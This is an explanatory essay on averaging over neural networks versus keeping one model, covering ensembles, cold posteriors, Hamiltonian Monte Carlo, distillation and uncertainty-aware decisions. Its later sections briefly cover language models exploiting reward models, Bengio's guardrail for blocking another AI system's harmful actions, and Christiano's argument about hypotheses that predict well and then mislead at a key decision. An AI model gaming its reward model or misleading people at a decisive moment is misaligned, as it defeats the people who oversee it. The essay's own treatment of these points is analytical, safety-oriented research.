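If larger networks agreed on everything, discarding all but one of them would cost nothing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast disagreement falls, using web text from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. In families of models that differ only in seed, the entropy measure falls roughly as

N^(−γ)

where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.13 and 0.19. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce disagreement by about 26% to 36%, and it takes roughly 40 to 200 times as many to halve it. The largest models in these families have just under ten billion parameters, so applying the formula to the biggest current models is an extrapolation.

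Disagreement changed little once the models had trained on more than about 25 bytes of data per parameter. The researchers tested this by training their own small models, which read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, on up to 400 bytes per parameter. In simple statistical models, by contrast, doubling the data halves the variance of the posterior. The researchers could not properly test the effect of more data on the public models, because engineers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the public checkpoints from the middle of a run have not gone through that stage.

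A longer context also did little to reduce disagreement. It dropped over the first few tokens and then depended only weakly on context length, including in one set of tests with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. This makes sense because a longer context mainly reduces uncertainty about the process behind a text, rather than uncertainty about the weights.

Disagreement was generally higher on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on web text. Within web text, it fell more slowly with size for tokens that are hard to predict, so these tokens account for a growing share of the remaining disagreement. Disagreement can be complete on a few tokens even when the average over all tokens is low.

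Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of the models' avoidable loss, the loss that a perfect predictor would not have, shows up as disagreement. They measured disagreement in a closely related way, by how much pooling the models' predictions lowers their average log loss. The three models with 9.7 billion parameters have an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. If the lowest possible loss is 0.334, the avoidable part is 0.113. After a correction for the small number of models, disagreement accounts for about 0.016 of this, or 14%. The models share the remaining 86% of the error, as when all three shape rules mislabel the blue triangle.

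The lowest possible loss is uncertain, and at 0.260, the bottom of the researchers' range, the share falls from 14% to 9%. If the lowest possible loss is 0.334, the share is 9% for the smallest models in the same family, which have 447 million parameters. The share rises with model size because, although larger models disagree less, the error they have in common falls even faster.

All these figures come from models trained separately from the start. Training one model part of the way and then making several copies that see the remaining data in different orders would take much less compute. The researchers tried this with their small byte-level models, splitting off the copies at several points in training, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that copies that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than fully separate runs, and that copies that share the first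 90% disagree about 82% less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, reduced the disagreement between copies by a further factor of two to four. Comparing such copies would therefore overstate how much the data determine the models' predictions on new inputs.

### When disagreement disappears

Low disagreement can also come from averaging inside each model. Suppose half of all trained networks give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. Two networks, one of each kind, have a disagreement of 0.92 bits. If we put the networks into random groups of 100 and treat each group's average as a single prediction, the groups all predict close to 0.5, and the expected disagreement between them is only about 0.007 bits. The networks still disagree as much as before, but nearly all of the disagreement is within the groups,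 so comparing the groups' averages doesn't reveal it.

Kirsch proves that disagreement between groups of models vanishes as the groups grow, and calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. He demonstrated it by dividing 24 copies of ResNet-50, trained on small colour photographs, into groups of different sizes and showing them pictures of house numbers, which were unlike their training data. Larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement was less useful for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

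Kirsch found a similar effect in single networks. When he made simple networks for handwritten digits wider, their accuracy stayed about the same but separately trained copies disagreed less. He suggests that a wide network may act as an ensemble, because each layer combines signals from many units. Each copy would then output something close to an average, and the disagreement would remain inside each network. To support this, he split larger image classifiers into smaller sub-models and recovered some disagreement between them, though he accepts that other explanations could fit the results. Unlike the groups of ResNets, the wider digit networks became slightly better at recognising unfamiliar pictures, so their disagreement was no less useful for being lower.

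A further reason for caution is that, in the theory of very wide networks, separately trained networks can agree completely on an input where samples from the Bayesian posterior disagree. According to Kirsch, under suitable conditions, infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent all end at the same function, whatever their starting weights, so they agree on every input. The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used to estimate the posterior is also an infinite-width limit, but samples from it still differ on new inputs.

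## Whether averaging over networks predicts better

Averaging the predictions of several networks gives a lower expected log loss than using one of them picked at random, by Jensen's inequality. Bayesian averaging may still predict worse than ordinary training, however, if every network drawn from the posterior is much worse than the one gradient descent returns. Experiments are needed to determine whether the benefit of averaging outweighs this disadvantage for real networks.

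### Cold posteriors

As of early 2020, nobody had publicly reported using a Bayesian neural network in industry. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, asked whether the posterior itself predicts badly. They studied ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs, and a second network that judged whether film reviews were positive. Their sampler adds noise to gradient descent, and in the long run it visits a weight setting w with probability proportional to

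(P(D | w) × P(w))^(1/T)

At a temperature T of 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a sharper, "cold" posterior. A temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. For the three shape rules, T = 0.1 would change the posteriors of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01. The average would then favour the label 1 for a blue square, as the MAP estimate does.

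On both tasks, the average at temperature T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained by gradient descent. On the photographs, lowering T below 0.1 improved both accuracy and log loss, and the average beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the average predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. SafeBayes instead corrects the posterior by giving the data less weight.

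Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. Their sampler passed several checks of its accuracy, and on small networks with artificial data it agreed closely with a more exact method. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect, and they calculated that collecting more samples wouldn't either. The prior seemed a more likely cause. It gave each weight a standard Gaussian distribution, and a ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it typically assigned almost every photograph to the same few classes. But cooling still helped with every prior width they tried, so they left the question open.

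### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spent far more computation on sampling the posterior accurately. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface. The height of the surface is −ln(P(D | w) × P(w)), so probable weights lie low. To produce each new sample, the computer:

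1. gives the ball a push in a random direction;
2. simulates its frictionless path in many small steps, using the gradient over the whole training set;
3. moves to the end of the path with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the change in the ball's total energy, and otherwise stays at the old weights.

An exact simulation would conserve energy, so the computer would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors of simulating in finite steps, so the samples follow the posterior if the chain runs long enough. The ball can also travel a long way between samples, whereas a sampler that takes small random steps spends much of its time retracing its path.

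Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each path to π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior, which would give independent samples if the posterior were a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each path took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each. In total, the chains took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for an ordinary training run. Each sample took about an hour on 512 specialised processors.

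The table shows each method's results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption. The last column shows how often each method chose the same label as the HMC average on ordinary images. For HMC, that column compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
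| One trained network | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational approximation | 800 | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| HMC | about 61 million | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |

The variational approximation fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) had a lower log loss than all the alternatives on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and film reviews. In a short trial with 50 samples, its log loss on CIFAR-10 was about 0.33. But on corrupted images, both its log loss and its accuracy were poor.

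Izmailov and colleagues attribute both results to the quality of the individual samples. A posterior sample fits the training data less closely than a trained network does, and it predicts worse on its own. For some test photographs, some samples gave the true label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Averaging more than made up for these errors on ordinary images, but it could not make up for them on images unlike the training data, partly because the weights on pixels that were always black in training varied randomly. In a test on very noisy handwritten digits, a single HMC sample was right about 20% of the time and a trained network nearly 60%.

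Cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 closed this gap on the noisy digits. This cooling narrows the prior, so a weight that the data don't determine varies about 32 times less. That may be why cooling worked better here than in the later experiments on black pixels, which raised only the likelihood to a power and left the prior unchanged.

### Data augmentation

The HMC average needed no cooling on ordinary test data, which conflicts with the cold-posterior result. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the conflict to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. They ran Wenzel's code with and without it:

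| Training images | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log loss at T = 1 | Log loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Lowering the temperature helped only when the data were augmented. Augmentation provides extra information, since a flipped photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, but the likelihood counts each image only once. A lower temperature gives the data more weight, which may roughly correct for the undercounting. Wenzel and colleagues had considered the same explanation, but in their test, which they called slightly inconclusive, lowering the temperature still helped without augmentation.

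Augmentation can't explain the results on the film reviews, because neither group used it there. Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC, found the best accuracy and log loss on the reviews at T = 1. The choice of prior mattered little, with three shapes of prior giving accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

Leaving out augmentation makes the posterior easier to define, but it also weakens the ordinary network. With augmentation, the single ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for the HMC average. The comparison isn't exact, because their network had about 9,000 more training images and a slightly different design. Still, flipping and cropping the images would have improved accuracy on this task more than 61 million passes of Bayesian sampling.

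### Did the chains cover the posterior?

Bushnaq thinks that networks generalise well because simple functions occupy more weight space. On this view, gradient descent should do no better than Bayesian updating. He summarised the study as finding that the sampled average generalises worse than networks trained by gradient descent, which would contradict his view. However, he doubts that the HMC samples represent the posterior.

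The summary is wrong for ordinary test images, where the sampled average was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than a single network and 1.2 points more accurate than the ensemble. These results fit Bushnaq's view. The summary is closer to the results on corrupted images, where the sampled average was 6.1 points less accurate than the ensemble and about as accurate as a single network.

He also doubted the sampler. Izmailov and colleagues used a statistic called R̂ to check whether their chains had explored the same distribution. It compares the spread of a quantity across all the chains with its spread within each chain, and a value near 1 means the chains cover a similar range. For the predicted probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most weights also had low values, but some had very high ones. The chains therefore mixed well in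 function space but not fully in weight space.

Bushnaq objects that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so the chains have to mix in weight space. He suspects that they jump rapidly from basin to basin and spend too little time in the large ones. The sampled average would then overrepresent functions that occupy little volume, which he expects to generalise poorly.

Poor mixing in weight space may not affect the predictions, because the chains may have explored copies of the same networks with the units in a different order. Even when the chains mix well in function space, they could all have missed the same region of the posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues accept that no check can rule this out.

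Rapid jumping between basins is unlikely to cause the error Bushnaq suspects. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior and another holds 10%. HMC's acceptance rule balances the moves in each direction, so a chain in the small basin is nine times as likely to leave at the next step as a chain in the large one. A chain that jumps often therefore soon spends about 90% of its time in the large basin. If the chains rarely jump, the share of time spent in each basin is more likely to be wrong, because it depends on where the chains started. Izmailov and colleagues think a single chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated basins. The HMC average may therefore differ from the exact Bayesian average by an unknown amount.

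### Are ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, weighting them equally. Many researchers call this an alternative to Bayesian averaging, while Wilson and Izmailov regard it as an approximation of Bayesian averaging. The equal weights would be correct if each training run produced a random draw from the posterior.

The agreement figures in the table give this some support. The ensemble matched the HMC average on 91.5% of ordinary images, close to the 94.0% agreement between HMC's own chains. It also matched the average more often than the variational approximation did, which researchers accept as Bayesian. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) also treats ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference.

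On corrupted images, though, the ensemble's agreement with HMC fell to 79.3%, while HMC's chains still agreed with each other on 86.0%. The ensemble was also much more accurate than HMC on these images, so it can't have been closely approximating the HMC average. Izmailov and colleagues also compared several samplers that need less computation than HMC. The two that best matched HMC's probabilities on ordinary images were less accurate on corrupted ones than simpler samplers.

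Ensembles also keep giving each network equal weight as the data accumulate, while the Bayesian average shifts its weight towards one hypothesis, as in Minka's example. The success of ensembles is good evidence for averaging networks, but weaker evidence for weighting them by the posterior.

Ensembles do not reliably provide the caution expected of a Bayesian method either. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on three artificial datasets with known probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on data like the training set, meaning that outcomes they gave a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. But none of the neural-network methods, including ensembles, consistently became less certain far from the training data. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three datasets.

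### Language models with limited text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They studied how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power, because the computing power companies use for training grows much faster than the supply of web text.

They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on other text. With the usual settings, extra passes through the data or extra parameters eventually made the models overfit, and the best loss was 3.75. They prevented this overfitting by raising the weight decay to as much as 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The loss then fell steadily as they increased the model from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to these losses and extended it to estimate that a single model of unlimited size would reach 3.43.

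They then trained several 300-million-parameter models, each with its own starting weights and order of examples. A single model had a loss of 3.57. As the number of models K grew, the ensemble's loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34, and the gap shrank roughly as 1/K. The gap is 0.23 for one model and would be about 0.08 for three, so an ensemble of three already does better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

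The best settings for one model are not the best for an ensemble. When Kim and colleagues doubled the number of passes and halved the weight decay, each model overfitted more, but the ensemble's limit improved to 3.27. They suggest that overfitting may help the models learn different things from the same text. Increasing both the number of models and their size gave the lowest estimate:

| Recipe | Loss |
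|---|---|
| Usual settings, best result | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 (limit) |
| The same ensemble with retuned settings | 3.27 (limit) |
| Ever more models of ever-larger size | 3.17 (limit) |

A drop from 3.43 to 3.17 means that the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 3.2% to 4.2%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual settings would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last recipe. This estimate depends on several fitted curves, some of them fitted to the results of others. Without extrapolation to unlimited size, the estimate is 3.75 times as much text for their best ensemble, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much for their best single model.

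Ensembles of small models did not always do better. With 150 million parameters per model, the estimated loss stayed above 3.43 even for an unlimited number of models. Ensembles had an advantage at all four amounts of text tested, but the largest was 1.6 billion tokens, and large language models now train on trillions.

Averaging may help less when text is plentiful. In the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, disagreement accounted for about 0.016 nats per byte, or roughly 0.06 per token if a token averages four bytes. The corresponding gain for the 300-million-parameter models is 0.23. This comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ.

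Kim and colleagues also tested ensembles by further training a three-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. After several passes through four billion tokens, a single model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

### Averaging logits

These ensembles are not posterior averages. Kim and colleagues average the models' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, which gives

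P(y) ∝ (P₁(y) × P₂(y) × … × P_K(y))^(1/K)

Averaging the models' logits gives the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. A Bayesian would average the probabilities themselves. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the logits gives 0.89 because the confident model has more influence.

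Logit averaging has a guarantee of its own. Let Z be the sum of the geometric means over all possible outcomes, before rescaling. Z is never more than 1, and the log loss of the combined prediction is

average of the separate log losses + ln Z

Since ln Z is never positive, the combined prediction's loss is at most the average of the models' losses, whatever the outcome. In the example, Z is 0.71, so the combined loss is 0.35 nats below that average.

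The equal weights are also far from what Bayes' rule would give if these few models were the only hypotheses. Suppose two models start out equally probable and their training losses differ by 0.001 nats per token. Over 200 million tokens, the difference adds up to 200,000 nats, so the model with the lower loss would be e^200,000 times as probable as the other. The Bayesian average would be practically the same as using that model alone. A posterior over all weight settings need not concentrate on one model in this way, because it also depends on how much volume surrounds each model.

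Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li to explain why ensembles help. If several features of the data each predict the right answer, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. The benefit depends on training the networks separately. When Kim's team trained ten models together to improve their joint prediction, the result was only 0.02 better than a single model.

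### Distilling an ensemble into one network

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation per prediction as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided this extra computation by distillation. They generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture.

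The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the best ordinary model of that size had 3.57, and the distilled model had 3.36. The distilled model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain, and its loss was also below the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size under ordinary training.

So some setting of the network's 300 million weights predicts almost as well as the ensemble, but ordinary training on the original text didn't find it. This doesn't show that gradient descent got stuck, because ordinary training rewards a close fit to the original text, and the distilled weights may fit that text less well. Training on the generated text gives gradient descent a different target, and it reaches a better model.

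Some of the gain doesn't require an ensemble. The team generated text from one 300-million-parameter model and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture that included this text. The new model did better than its teacher and matched the 3.43 limit, achieving more than half of the ensemble's gain. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret such self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of the teacher and the new model.

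Later results fit this interpretation. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that combining self-distilled models does not lower the ensemble's limiting loss, which suggests that self-distillation and ensembling provide much the same benefit. By contrast, ensembles of models trained with rephrased text, or with either of two related methods, had limiting losses at least 0.12 lower than ensembles trained only on the original text.

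Theory also supports distilling models that reason in steps. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies an ensemble that chooses each step by majority vote. It needs more models as the reasoning gets longer, so it takes a lot of compute to run. The paper proves that a single model can learn from the ensemble's answers to new prompts, without anyone supplying the correct reasoning. The majority vote may follow a rule that no single model in the class can express, so the new model may have to approximate it.

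### The cost of averaging

Distillation reduces the compute needed for prediction but still requires training the ensemble first. Training K models of the same size takes K times as much compute as training one, and *q0* (2026) argues that independent runs take too much compute when pretraining a large language model. It proposes saving several models from a single run, training later ones partly on the predictions of earlier ones, and learning how much weight to give each. But models that share part of their training disagree less than independent ones, so there is less to gain from averaging them.

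Sampling the posterior with HMC would take far more computation. Kim and colleagues trained their best single 300-million-parameter model with 16 passes through the data. If HMC needed as many steps for that model as it did for ResNet-20, one sample would take about as much computation as 4,400 training runs. The true number depends on the prior and the step size, and could be much higher or lower. For ResNet-20, HMC used about 2,400 times as many passes as the ensemble of 50 networks and was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images.

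## What decisions lose when only one model is kept

In the tests on photographs and mathematics, averaging raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more damage than others, so the gain may justify the extra computing even if it looks small.

### An act that gains 5 or loses 100

Suppose that hypothesis A has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts that a certain act will gain 5. Hypothesis B has the other 10% and predicts that the act will lose 100. Doing nothing gains nothing. The expected value of the act is

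0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5

Someone who keeps both hypotheses does nothing. Someone who keeps only A expects to gain 5, and acts.

These two people get the same score on an accuracy test, because both consider a gain more likely and both are right 90% of the time. Their average log losses can also be nearly equal. If the one who keeps A allows a little room for error and gives the gain a probability of 0.99, their expected log loss on this question is 0.47, against 0.33 for the one who averages. But if only one question in 1,000 is like this and the two agree on the rest, their average losses differ by just 0.00014. The room for error doesn't change the decision, because at 0.99 the act still has an expected value of 3.95. The act is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is below 5/105, or 4.8%.

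The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a similar example in the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot faces two doors, and two equally probable theories fit everything it has seen. In the first theory, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. In the second, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that picks one theory at random goes left half the time, and people die in half of those cases, so the risk of deaths is 25%. A robot that keeps both theories goes right because neither theory predicts deaths there, even though it gets no cake if the second theory is true.

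Neither example requires the decision-maker to have a list of hypotheses when it decides. A single network that has learned to output the average of the hypotheses' predictions, for instance by distillation from an ensemble, would assign a probability of 0.1 to the loss of 100 and reject the act.

### Knowing what to check

The average alone is not enough to decide what to find out. Suppose A has probability 0.9, acting gains 5 if A is true, and a test that costs 1 reveals whether A or B is true. Someone who keeps both hypotheses can test first and act only if A is true, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Someone who keeps only A expects 5 from acting at once and 4 from testing first, so they never test.

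If the 10% came from chance within a single hypothesis, the average prediction would be the same, but we would learn nothing from a test. If a network averages over hypotheses in its context, an engineer can tell the two cases apart by feeding it each possible test result and checking how far its prediction moves.

In the coloured shapes example, the surviving hypotheses can be used to choose which label to ask for next. Their posteriors were 0.40 for "1 if square", 0.35 for "1 if red" and 0.25 for "1 only if red and square". The label of another red square would add no information, because all three rules predict the same one. Their disagreement, measured in bits as before, is 0.93 for a red circle and 0.97 for a blue square. Someone who asks about the blue square first, and then about the red circle if necessary, needs 1.6 questions on average to identify the rule. Someone who kept only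 "1 if square" would be certain of every label and so would see no reason to ask.

### Trying things in proportion to doubt

Sometimes the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Suppose treatment X cures 60% of patients. Treatment Y is new, and cures either 80% (with probability 0.4) or 30% (with probability 0.6). X looks better whether a hospital uses Y's most probable cure rate (30%) or its expected cure rate (50%). A hospital that always gives the treatment with the best current estimate therefore never tries Y, even if Y cures 80%.

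A Bayesian who plans ahead can do better. Giving Y to one patient loses 0.1 expected cures. But there is a 50% chance that it works, which would raise Y's expected cure rate to 62%, and switching to Y would then gain 0.02 expected cures per later patient. Trying Y therefore increases expected cures overall if more than ten patients are still to come. However, planning like this quickly becomes infeasible with many options and many steps.

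William Thompson proposed a simpler rule in 1933, now known as Thompson sampling. Before each decision, the hospital draws one hypothesis from the posterior, acts as if it were true, and then updates the posterior on the result. The first patient gets Y with probability 0.4, the probability that Y is better. If Y cures the patient, that probability rises to 0.64, and if Y fails, it falls to 0.16. As results come in, the hospital settles on the better treatment.

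Thompson sampling needs only draws from the posterior, not an average over it, and training produces such draws if Mingard and colleagues are right. But each decision needs a new draw. A hospital that made one draw and kept using it would give X forever with probability 0.6. Engineers who train a network once and never retrain it have the same problem. They could approximate new draws by keeping an ensemble of networks and using a random member for each decision.

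The rule suits repeated decisions in which mistakes do little harm. Someone following it would, 90% of the time, take the act that gains 5 or loses 100.

### A learner that asks when its models disagree

Where mistakes are expensive, a learner can ask someone instead of experimenting. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator and hands the decision back when its models of that person disagree. It starts with a prior over a list of possible demonstrator policies and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step the learner:

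1. ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it;
2. takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it;
3. asks the demonstrator to choose with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose four models of a driver have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The learner keeps the first three. If they give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the lowest probability of braking is 0.5 and the lowest probability of carrying on is 0.1. The learner therefore brakes with probability 0.5, carries on with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.4. With α = 1, it would keep only the top model, whose probabilities sum to 1, so it would never ask.

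Taking the minimum probability that the models assign to each action distinguishes uncertainty about which model is right from randomness in the driver's behavior. If one model gives braking a probability of 100% and an equally probable model gives it 0%, the minimums for braking and not braking are both zero, and the learner asks. If both models give braking a probability of 50%, the learner brakes half the time without asking. Averaging would give braking a probability of 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

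Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the questions. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of possible actions and w the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Then

E Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the learner asks less and less often, but it may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking after that. By another theorem, the true model stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the probability that the learner takes any given action without asking the demonstrator is no higher than the probability that she would take it.

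None of this assumes that the learner can start again after a mistake. Earlier theory dealt with repeated episodes, which suits a learner that is returned to a starting state even after a serious failure.

The bound is extremely loose. In the toy example, the learner picks restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and has 531,441 models of how the agent does it. With α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs, the learner asked the agent roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for some 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks, far faster than the logarithm in Solomonoff's bound. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible.

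### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same set of kept hypotheses to decide whether to block an action proposed by another AI system. They compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is outvoted, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's.

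Their bound is

P(harm | action, truth) ≤ max P(harm | action, h)

where the maximum runs over the kept hypotheses h. It holds at every step, for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ × w.

The proof uses the fact that when the data come from the true hypothesis, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. If the posterior never falls that low, it always exceeds α, so the true hypothesis is always in the kept set, and the maximum over that set is at least as high as the true hypothesis's estimate.

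If the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, a less demanding rule works: use the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Once there is enough data, this hypothesis never understates the probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Both results assume that:

- the list of hypotheses is countable and gives the truth a positive prior;
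- somebody has specified what counts as harm, and each hypothesis gives it a probability;
- the computer has the exact posterior.

The maximum also does not weight the kept hypotheses by their probability. Suppose an act gains 5 but loses 100 if B is true, the truth has a prior of 0.1, and δ is 0.05, so α must be below 0.005. The rule correctly blocks the act when B has a posterior of 10%, but it also blocks the act when B's posterior is 1% and the expected value is 3.95.

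Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. With a very small α, the guardrail (the check that blocks risky actions) rejected nearly everything, so the player rarely died but won little. With α near 1, it rejected little and the player often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that uses the average probability of harm. The average therefore captured most of the benefit in this experiment, and the reason to prefer the maximum is its guarantee.

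### Bengio's programme in 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the project's main theoretical statement so far. The plan is now to train a single neural network to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, rather than to search an explicit list of theories for the most cautious one. The network could answer directly, or propose several possible explanations and average over them. A guardrail would then withhold any answer that raises the predicted odds of harm too far above those of giving no answer.

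The training data would mark the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X", so that the network has to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Under these conditions, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most their product, 0.1%. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, and the paper gives arguments for this but no measurements.

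The bound is also relative to the posterior, so if the exact posterior understates a danger, a predictor that matches it perfectly will too. Bengio and colleagues treat this as out of scope, along with misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of larger systems built around the predictor. For marking the training data, they give only a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Funding is less of a constraint than it was. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure.

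### When the truth is missing or the errors are shared

All these guarantees fail under misspecification, when none of the hypotheses is exactly true. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model will exactly match a real demonstrator. They think it plausible that if the closest model on the list rarely causes a disaster, the learner will rarely cause one either, but they have not proved it. The posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, but even that hypothesis can be wrong about a rare harm, because rare events contribute little to the measure of closeness.

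Leaving out the true hypothesis is most dangerous when the remaining hypotheses agree. All three shape rules label a blue triangle 0, so a learner that asks only when its rules disagree would not ask about it. Someone who kept only one of the rules would make the same mistake, so keeping all three is no worse here, but it may create false confidence.

Companies train language models to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that using an ensemble of several reward models reduces this exploitation, since an answer that exploits one may score badly with another. The ensemble helped more when the reward models were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some exploits survived, because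 every reward model in the ensemble made the same mistake.

A small ensemble can also miss a hypothesis that the full posterior contains. If five networks are independent draws from the posterior, and B has a posterior probability of 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of them is B. All five would then recommend the act that may lose 100. It takes 29 networks to have a 95% chance of including B at least once, and about 300 for a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1%.

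### Hypotheses that predict well and then mislead

A mixture gives weight to every hypothesis that has predicted well, whatever it predicts next. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that this is a danger for Solomonoff induction. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. Those beings could work out that someone relies on Solomonoff induction and choose outputs that match that person's data. When an important decision came, they could output a false prediction that served their ends.

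The argument is speculative, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any misleading hypothesis. Suppose such a hypothesis has a program ten bits shorter than the true one's and makes identical predictions until the decision. It starts with 1,024 times as much weight, and no data seen before the decision can change that ratio. At the decision, the mixture assigns 99.9% probability to the misleading hypothesis's prediction. Solomonoff's bound permits this because it limits the total error but not when the error occurs, and a single disaster adds only about 6.9 nats to the total.

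Keeping a single hypothesis offers no protection, because the MAP estimate would be the misleading one and a posterior draw would almost certainly be too. Keeping the other hypotheses preserves some information about the truth, but only a rule that responds to disagreement can use it. If α is below 1/1,025, Cohen and colleagues' learner keeps both hypotheses and asks for help when they diverge, whereas a weighted vote would follow the misleading one.

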